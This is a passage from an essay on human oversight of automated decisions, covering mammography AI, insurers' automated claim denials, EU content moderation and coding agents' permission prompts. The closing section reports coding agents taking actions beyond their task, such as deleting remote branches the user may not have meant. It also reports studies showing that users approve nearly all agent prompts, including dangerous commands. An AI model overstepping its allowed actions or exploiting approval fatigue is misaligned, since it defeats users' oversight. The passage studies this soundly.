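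The comparison group may also have made AI look somewhat better. Its second readers saw the first reader's verdict too, and Cymek's second inspectors spent less time searching under that arrangement. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI would outperform two radiologists who could not see each other's answers.

### Objecting after the first verdict

The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women, with two radiologists independently reading each scan. The 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. If the software rated a scan highly suspicious, an alert appeared only after a radiologist using the AI had called the scan normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

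The software showed this alert on 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted it on 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, and 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, although the other reader might have caught some of them anyway. After adjustment for who read the scan and the AI's prediction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same number of women. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because the study did not randomly assign scans, and the software's maker, Vara, took part in the research.

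These radiologists had a clearer job than Skitka's co-pilots. Each had to give a verdict on the whole scan, and the software alerted that reader only when it disagreed with his or her own verdict. A co-pilot could miss an event without anyone knowing whether he or she had looked. Schlicker and colleagues' participants also gave a verdict first, and this did not protect them from an AI that repeatedly contradicted them. But the German alert appeared on fewer than 1% of scans, and only after a radiologist had found nothing, so it could not lead a radiologist to dismiss a suspicion.

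The same software also tagged scans it rated normal before the radiologist gave a verdict. It tagged 59% of the AI group's scans, and radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on untagged scans. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans. In the comparison group, where radiologists could not see the tags, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had rated normal. That is 13 cancers per 100,000 scans with the tag visible and 23 without it. The numbers are small and other differences between the groups could explain them, but one would expect this pattern if the tag made radiologists less careful. At the comparison group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 16 more cancers among the tagged scans, far fewer than the 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted an alert.

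## Insurance doctors who sign off automated denials

When a US health insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, the decision can involve a program, a company doctor, the patient, the patient's own doctor and, if the patient appeals far enough, an outside reviewer. Any of these people could catch a wrong denial. Many states require a doctor to review the claim before the insurer refuses it, but the company doctor may not look at the case, and most patients don't appeal.

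### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system that the insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. Software compares the codes on a bill with this list and pays the claim automatically if they match. If they don't, it sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors. According to former employees, the directors signed denials of these claims in batches without opening the patients' records. Each patient then received a letter with a doctor's signature.

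Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

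If the former employees are right, the software's signal always reached a doctor with full authority, who almost never looked at it, so a clearer explanation would not have helped. Cigna also sent its directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, but this is not the kind of accountability that reduced errors in Skitka's experiments.

Cigna replied that PxDx is "simple sorting technology" that speeds up payments to doctors. PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost services, and Cigna pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically. The check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for a denied claim. These points suggest that a wrong denial usually does modest harm, but they don't show how many of the remaining 6% of claims Cigna was right to refuse.

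The claim about speed also depends on what Cigna did before. PxDx could hardly have made payment faster for one nerve test, because Cigna was already paying every claim for it without review when it considered adding the test to the list in 2014. Cigna estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

Nobody read the files, probably because individual review would have cost more than it saved. The expected saving was about $135 per denial, while former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. An insurer that had to read every file would probably just pay many of these claims, as Cigna had done.

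### Is PxDx artificial intelligence?

According to every published description, PxDx looks up pairs of codes in a list that people wrote and learns nothing from data, so it is not AI in the usual modern sense. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is even an "algorithm". This is hard to accept, since a fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary meaning of the word.

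The case is still useful evidence about AI oversight because the doctor would be in the same position if a neural network had chosen the claims. If anything, PxDx should be easier to oversee, because anyone can state the reason for a denial in one sentence.

### How one denial came to light

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, telling him the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He asked for an external review. Seven months after the test, a doctor who didn't work for Cigna read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

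Two company doctors had the authority to correct this denial, and neither did. The second at least gave a specific reason, which van Terheyden could dispute because he could hardly document a deficiency without a test. He was also a physician and unusually persistent, which helped him.

Some critics thought ProPublica had treated Cigna unfairly. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* points out that nobody published the diagnosis code on the bill, so readers can't tell whether the test qualified under Cigna's policy. This is a good reason not to call the denial a software error. The software may have applied the policy correctly to the code it had, and the policy may still have been wrong for this patient. Only someone who reads the patient's record can catch that kind of mistake, which is the reason to have a doctor review the claim.

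RACmonitor also suggests that a medical director who helped write the coverage policy could fairly sign the denials that follow from it. On this view, the doctor exercises medical judgement once, in advance, for thousands of patients. That would be a reasonable way to decide coverage for a list of routine tests if insurers described it openly, but Cigna's policyholders say their plans promised something else.

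### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They said their plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, but that Cigna had left the decision to the PxDx system. Cigna answered that its doctors did make the decisions, since they used the system.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this reading. The judge held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling interprets the plan but does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

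The judge dismissed three plaintiffs' complaints about PxDx because he found that the system had not handled their insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx denial produces a letter listing the services billed, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. The three plaintiffs had no such letter and offered no evidence to contradict the officer. The judge also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits.

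A letter with those details explains more than "not medically necessary", but it is most useful to a doctor's billing staff, who can recognise a wrong code and send the bill again. One plaintiff received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned how Cigna used the system only from ProPublica's article.

The lawsuit names Cigna companies as defendants, not the doctors whose signatures appear on the letters. A doctor who signed without seeing the file could easily become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, but so far the legal pressure has been on the company. ProPublica's report also led a House committee to investigate Cigna, according to HealthLeaders. In August 2026 the two remaining named plaintiffs and Cigna filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). It proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of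 patients. The trial date was 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The other large dispute is over nH Predict, which has a better claim to be called AI. It uses the records of about six million earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for members of Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans provide benefits under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

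The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His story appears in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), by a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage.

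UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. The company says these doctors don't rely on nH Predict, and that coordinators use it to plan for the patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the stay should continue.

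Even on this account, the tool could affect the outcome by influencing when someone asks whether the patient still needs care. A coordinator who reviews a stay on the day the software predicted it would end may be more inclined to refer it for possible denial. Potter adds that, according to internal documents reported by the news outlet STAT, naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length in 2023, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, the coordinators would have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, however much they knew about the patient.

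When coverage is about to end, the nursing facility gives the patient a standard notice. The patient gets a detailed explanation only after appealing, and so must decide whether to appeal before seeing the detailed reasons for ending coverage. Medicare regulates both documents, and UnitedHealth did not design this sequence.

No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone's care. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's development, coordinators' incentives and the internal AI Review Board, but not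 the source code. UnitedHealth therefore also had staff overseeing its AI, though what they checked is not yet public.

The order also cites a 2024 report by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This finding doesn't show that the tool caused the increase, or that the additional denials were wrong.

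In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to represent a class, and aimed to have the case ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may change, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended a deadline for expert evidence and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

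### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

As Potter explains, the 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980 denials.

For Medicare Advantage as a whole, Potter cites 2023 data compiled by KFF, a health-policy organisation, on requests for approval before treatment. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

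Appeals therefore overturned about 10% of all denials. The overall error rate depends on how many of the 88% that nobody appealed were wrong. The table assumes that 80% of appeals succeeded, that every overturned denial was wrong, and that every upheld denial was right.

| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Share of all denials that were wrong | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
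|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 27% | 35% |
| 50% | 54% | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 12% |

The first row could be roughly right if patients and doctors appealed only when they had a strong case, while the last row could be right if the people who appealed were simply those with the time, health and help to do so. We can't distinguish between these possibilities from appeals data alone.

The assumptions behind the table are also imperfect. An insurer may reverse a denial because the appeal included a document that the first reviewer didn't have, so the first decision may have been reasonable. It may also uphold a wrong denial, as Cigna did with van Terheyden's first appeal. And doctors' offices fix some errors without an appeal, by correcting a code and sending the bill again.

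Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would go unappealed. Some of those patients would owe nothing and have no reason to complain. But an insurer that learns about its mistakes mainly from appeals will hear about few of them. It could learn much more by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

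### Requiring a clinician's decision

California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that an AI system, algorithm or other software tool may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Because the law covers simple software as well as AI, an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its tool is only a sorting program.

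A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file could not meet this standard. California law also requires insurers to give the clinical reasons for a denial. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case, and regulators would struggle to tell careful reading from a quick glance. Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment suggests that even a minimum time might not ensure careful reading. The law's reach is also limited because federal rules govern Medicare Advantage and many employers' health plans.

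Medicare's own pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It brings AI-assisted review to traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for few services. Technology companies screen requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. Software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one.

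WISeR's clinicians work from medical documents that the provider submits. If a request fails, the provider learns which requirements it did not meet and can resubmit it. The provider can understand these reasons and supply what is missing before the patient has to appeal. Like California, WISeR sets no minimum time for a review.

The companies' pay is a greater concern. Medicare gives them a share of the money saved when they prevent care it considers wasteful, with adjustments for quality. A clinician's employer can therefore profit from a refusal, even if the clinician reads the whole record. Counting approvals and refusals won't show whether this affects decisions. Medicare would need to have independent clinicians re-examine a sample of both. Approvals need review because software can approve useless or harmful treatments, and the rule requiring a clinician's decision doesn't cover approvals.

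## Content moderation: reasons given to users and to moderators

Like insurers, social media companies make many decisions against people and learn about many of their mistakes from those who complain. Software removes some posts automatically and sends others to professional moderators, who are a platform's oversight staff. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives people whose posts are removed the right to know why and two ways to challenge the removal.

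### A photograph removed from Facebook

In 2025 Facebook removed a picture by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. The photographer had blurred both nipples, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta.

Under Article 17 of the Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission requires the statement to be clear and specific and to cite the law or platform rule behind the decision. It must also disclose any use of automation.

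The user can then complain to the platform under Article 20, whose text appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. If the complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must give reasons for its answer. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. But a moderator could in principle still approve a program's answers as quickly as Cigna's doctors allegedly signed denials.

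Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body. The photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms and is free for users. It found that the photograph followed Meta's rules and recommended that Meta restore it for adults only. Meta put it back in March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an average of 65 days for a decision, which is too long for time-sensitive posts, such as one about an election the following week.

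The outside body can judge the removal, but its decisions are not binding. The platform only has to engage with them in good faith.

### Automated decisions and complaints

Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. A copy from September 2026 showed 3.8 billion statements over 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Most of the statements have little to do with speech, however. Kieran Maynard, who analyses the database on a personal website, points out that Google Shopping files the large majority, almost all about product listings.

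The figures for social media are smaller. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million statements from the eight largest platforms in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked almost all of its decisions as manual and reported making them on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. So nobody can work out from the database how often a program decides alone.

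The statements are often uninformative too. The most common violation in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". A user may receive more detail than the database records, but the photographer would have nothing to dispute if that were the only reason given.

Users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission rightly presents this as a success for users' rights, but it also means that platforms came to reject almost 50 million of their own decisions.

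### TikTok's numbers, from removals to reversals

As with insurance appeals, the reversal rate alone isn't enough to tell how many decisions were wrong. TikTok's figures allow a rough estimate, although the published count of complaints combines TikTok with Meta. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by the two companies and won 35% of the challenges, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*.

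| TikTok in the EU | Number | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on its own initiative, July to December 2025 | 258.7 million | TikTok's report |
| Wrong actions | 6.2 million | TikTok's stated positive predictive value, 97.6% |
| Complaints to TikTok | 8.5 million | The 16 million complaints, divided in proportion to each company's actions |
| Successful complaints | 3.0 million | The joint success rate, 35% |
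| Removals that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, April 2025 to March 2026 | 83 | Appeals Centre Europe |
| Removals that it overturned | 41 | Appeals Centre Europe |

On these figures, complaints would correct about half of TikTok's wrong actions, and the outside body would correct hardly any.

But the estimate implies that about 48% of users who suffered a wrong action complained successfully, while only about 2% of the others complained at all. That 22-fold difference is large, even though users who know they are innocent are surely more likely to object, so TikTok may be underestimating its errors. If its positive predictive value were 90%, it would have taken 26 million wrong actions in six months, and complaints would have corrected only about one in nine.

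The figures behind this estimate are also uncertain. The complaint figures are from a year before the action figures, and the actions may include restrictions milder than removal. TikTok also sent the database only 169 million statements for the 259 million actions in its report. Trujillo and colleagues found similar or larger gaps at LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube. No estimate would be needed if platforms published their complaints and reversals alongside the number of removals of the same kind.

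### What the outside body gets to see

Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform did not supply the post within 30 days, so the centre found for the user by default without seeing it. These default decisions do not show whether the platform was right, and frustrated users write to the centre every week.

The problem is worst for suspended accounts. Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not find the content, even though the user had supplied all the agreed details. A user can therefore receive a reason, use every available challenge and win without anyone outside the company checking the reason against the post.

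When the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases, including 52% of those about removed posts and 35% of those about suspended accounts. These figures show that many mistakes go uncorrected until someone independent reviews the case, but they aren't error rates for moderation in general, partly because platforms supplied the content in only some disputes.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Act places this duty on the platform, so the company would answer for a breach, not the moderator who handled the complaint.

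### Harmful posts that stay online

Users' complaints about decisions on their own posts expose only wrongful removals, however well the complaints system works. A user whose threat or racist insult stays up has no reason to complain, and the platform sends no statement of reasons because it has taken no action.

The platforms' own figures suggest that missed violations outnumber wrong actions. TikTok reports a sensitivity of 93.8%. Combined with its other figures, that implies about 17 million missed violations in six months, compared with 6 million wrong actions. Facebook reports a sensitivity of 52%, so it misses almost as many violations as it catches. YouTube's figure for user content is 0.15%, so low that the platforms can hardly all be measuring the same thing.

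Other people have to report what the platform misses. Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, and platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise. TikTok's report lists about 96,000 actions based on ordinary notices and 120 based on notices from trusted flaggers. Together, that is roughly one for every 2,700 actions TikTok took on its own initiative. These counts understate users' contribution because they leave out reports of content that breaks a platform's rules but isn't illegal.

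People who report content can also appeal to an outside body if the platform refuses to remove it. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 2,100 posts that platforms had left up and disagreed with the platform's decision on 63% of them. It disagreed on 70% of posts reported as hate speech and in 84% of cases from digiQ, a Slovak organisation. Most of digiQ's disputes were about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed.

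Platforms rarely corrected these errors after they were found. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar organisations, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In another case, it decided that a video of a newsreader, altered with AI to spread false news about the war in Ukraine, broke TikTok's rules. The video was still online in mid-April 2026.

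Notices also can't measure how much harmful content nobody reports. People who see a hateful post in a group that welcomes it may have little reason to report it. An outside audit can avoid this problem by sampling posts at random. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022 and had trained native speakers label a sample of 540,000. Three people judged each sampled tweet against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct.

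Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter was no more likely to have removed the violent ones, or those that had attracted the most attention early on. Scams were far more likely to disappear than hateful tweets. Users may have deleted some of the missing hateful tweets themselves, so Twitter probably removed fewer than 20%.

The audit covers only Twitter, before Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X, and moderation has changed a great deal since. But researchers would struggle to repeat the audit today. Twitter allowed wide access to public posts at the time. In its preliminary findings of October 2025, the Commission also accused TikTok and Meta of failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

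### Whether explanations change what users post

Explaining a removal can also teach users the rules, which might prevent violations even when it corrects no errors. The best-known evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators decide whether to explain a removal. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

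The moderators chose who received explanations, and they may have favoured newcomers who had made honest mistakes and might have improved anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences between users but did not assign explanations at random.

In 2024, Jhaver, Himanshu Rathi and Koustuv Saha studied bystanders using 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities. Users who saw explanations for the removal of other people's posts later posted and interacted more than similar users who had not. This is encouraging for a community that fears moderation will drive people away, although users who post more do not necessarily follow the rules better.

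These results give platforms a reason to give specific explanations for removals, because a user can't learn a rule from an explanation that doesn't name it. They don't show that explanations help anyone discover a wrongful removal. A user who stops posting nude photographs after a mistaken removal would still count as a success in a study of later removals.

### Explanations for professional moderators

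Moderators already know the rules, so an explanation has to help them in some other way. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations could save moderators time. They asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each, divided equally between three displays.

One display showed only the post. Another added the policy rule that the post had supposedly broken, which the researchers call a generic explanation. The last gave a structured explanation, which marked the relevant words and labelled their role. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it would label "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

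Structured explanations saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds. Generic explanations saved no time. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at the generic explanations only when in doubt, and another 12% said they had ignored them. 60% said they had used the structured explanations consistently. Only nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations, and three became slower. Those three had seen the structured explanations first, while they were still getting used to the posts.

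Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy. Their gain in speed therefore did not come from making more mistakes, but the explanations also did not help them catch more of the software's errors.

The researchers had planted such errors. In each display, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation when the display included one. Accuracy did not fall significantly on either group. The Snapchat moderators therefore seem to have resisted misleading explanations better than most radiologists in the mammogram experiments resisted misleading scores. Judging a short post is easier than reading a mammogram, and these moderators said it was important to read the whole post for context.

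The experiment's design limits this conclusion. The researchers measured accuracy against labels from crowdworkers, who may have been wrong when the professionals were right. They also took the correct explanations from a human-annotated dataset, because the best available model was too unreliable to produce them. Language models now write explanations easily, but a fluent paragraph takes longer to read than three coloured labels and may be more persuasive when wrong.

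### Wrong rationales from language models

The newer experiments on written rationales mostly involve people who are not professional moderators. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong explanations from GPT-3, an early language model, could lead crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful.

*Explain the Flag* (2026) helps explain how this happens. Annotators rated explanations that Claude and models based on Meta's Llama had written for hate speech flags. Explanations that defended a wrong flag scored lower for content but were still acceptably fluent. People asked to grade an explanation can evidently notice when it is poor, but a moderator with 18 seconds is judging the post, not the explanation, and may take fluent writing as a sign of good judgement.

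*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied end users who report illegal posts. The Act relies on these users to find what platforms miss. The researchers gave 450 people in Germany a simulated feed with two illegal posts and asked them to choose the law that each one broke. One group had no AI help, another saw a single suggested law with a rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several laws. For each person with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

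| Share who chose the right law | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against several laws |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Chance could explain the difference when the AI was right, but not the difference when it was wrong. If both differences are as large as measured, the single suggestion produces more correct reports only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. People given arguments on both sides also took about half a minute longer, and the reasons they wrote in their reports were no better.

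It isn't clear that the arguments made the difference. The single suggestion appeared already highlighted on the screen, whereas people who saw both sides had to choose for themselves. Removing the highlight alone might have achieved much of the benefit. Suggestions that were nearly right misled people most, such as the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. People more easily rejected a law that had nothing to do with the post.

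A rationale for a single answer can also help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. When the AI's answer was wrong, they recovered from the error 27.5% of the time if they saw only the answer and 47.5% of the time if they also saw a language model's explanation. With the explanation, they also agreed with more of the AI's correct answers.

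The contrast probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader who spots a faulty step can reject the conclusion. Whether a post is hateful can depend on slang, on who is speaking or on whether the author is quoting someone. A rationale based on a mistake about any of these may still be logical. The Snapchat moderators named slang, unknown symbols and missing cultural context as the usual causes of their uncertainty. An explanation that supplied this context could help them more than one that restated the rule.

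### Classifiers that act alone

Platforms have long let software remove posts without human review when its confidence score passes a threshold. Tonneau and colleagues tested this approach for hate speech on their labelled tweets. No threshold let the software catch most hateful tweets while leaving most others alone. Many mistakes involved tweets that were rude but didn't attack a protected group, or that quoted hateful language to criticise it. GPT-5.1, a more capable OpenAI model from 2025, caught most of the hateful tweets but also flagged far too many others.

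Hate speech is hard to remove automatically partly because it is rare. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and about half of these were among the 3.2% of tweets that the software scored highest. For every million tweets, a program that removed everything in that group would delete 32,000, of which roughly 1,450 would be hateful. That is about 21 wrong removals for each right one.

The same scores are much more useful for choosing which tweets moderators should read. At the Snapchat moderators' pace, reading those 32,000 tweets would take about 160 hours and would find half the hateful tweets in a million. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a similar system that also prioritized tweets attracting attention. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, it would have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of that exposure in English would have cost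 about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

These results are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect accuracy that platforms report. X, for instance, reports a positive predictive value of 99.8% and a sensitivity of 98.7%. Platforms' overall averages include spam, nudity and other content that software identifies more easily, which may explain much of the gap. Newer models could also do better than GPT-5.1, particularly if a platform trains them on its own decisions. But the people who labelled the tweets agreed only moderately about what was hateful, which limits how accurate any program can appear.

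### Replacing moderators with language models

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would get a second opinion from language models on some content before acting, according to Tech Policy Press's *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. In August 2025, TikTok said it would lay off moderators in favour of AI. Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* reported in November 2026 that the cuts were continuing and that dismissed workers were fighting them.

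Meta went further in March 2026, when it promised to deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut back on outside firms that supply its moderators. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that language models have taken over roughly half of human review requests. Meta plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

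Meta argues that the models do the job better. It says that in its latest tests they made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Those would be worthwhile gains, and language models should handle satire and new slang better than earlier classifiers. But Meta gives only averages, which could hide worse results in some languages, and has not explained how it determined which decisions were mistaken.

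However, some employees told the *Guardian* that the models miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Some of the remaining teams have half their former staff. These accounts are anonymous and come from people whose colleagues lost their jobs, and neither they nor Meta's averages can establish an error rate. But the complaint about languages is consistent with Tonneau and colleagues' finding that software performed particularly poorly outside European languages.

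Meta trained its moderation models partly on people's past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Those decisions show where the earlier system went wrong. If fewer people review appeals, Meta will have fewer new decisions to learn from, just as its models take on more of the work.

When a language model reviews what a classifier has flagged, it receives the reasons that a moderator used to see. It can read all of them without tiring, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier, and nobody outside the company can examine how it assessed a particular post. The Commission's database does not solve this problem, because it contains the stated reasons for each decision but not the post. The affected user has both the post and the reasons, but Meta's employees told the *Guardian* that users now find it much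 harder to reach anyone who can correct a mistake.

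## Coding agents: approval by the user or by an automated reviewer

Programmers are also handing review to language models, which here take the place of the end user. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programmer's task. A wrong command can delete data or expose a password, so agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask for permission before acting.

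Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent finds some that look abandoned, explains that it intends to delete them, shows the command and waits for approval. The programmer receives the explanation, has the authority to refuse, and knows better than anyone what the request meant. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

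### Why approval becomes a reflex

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session, and each request delays work that the programmer delegated to save time. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

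A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a programmer who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. To detect carelessness, researchers need to know which requests users should have refused and how many of those requests they did refuse.

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with alert fatigue. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an alternative to manual approval.

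People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven, roughly as many as an automated reviewer did. They had only 18 prompts to read, which described everyday actions such as spending money or sending a message.

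Another group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Users in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

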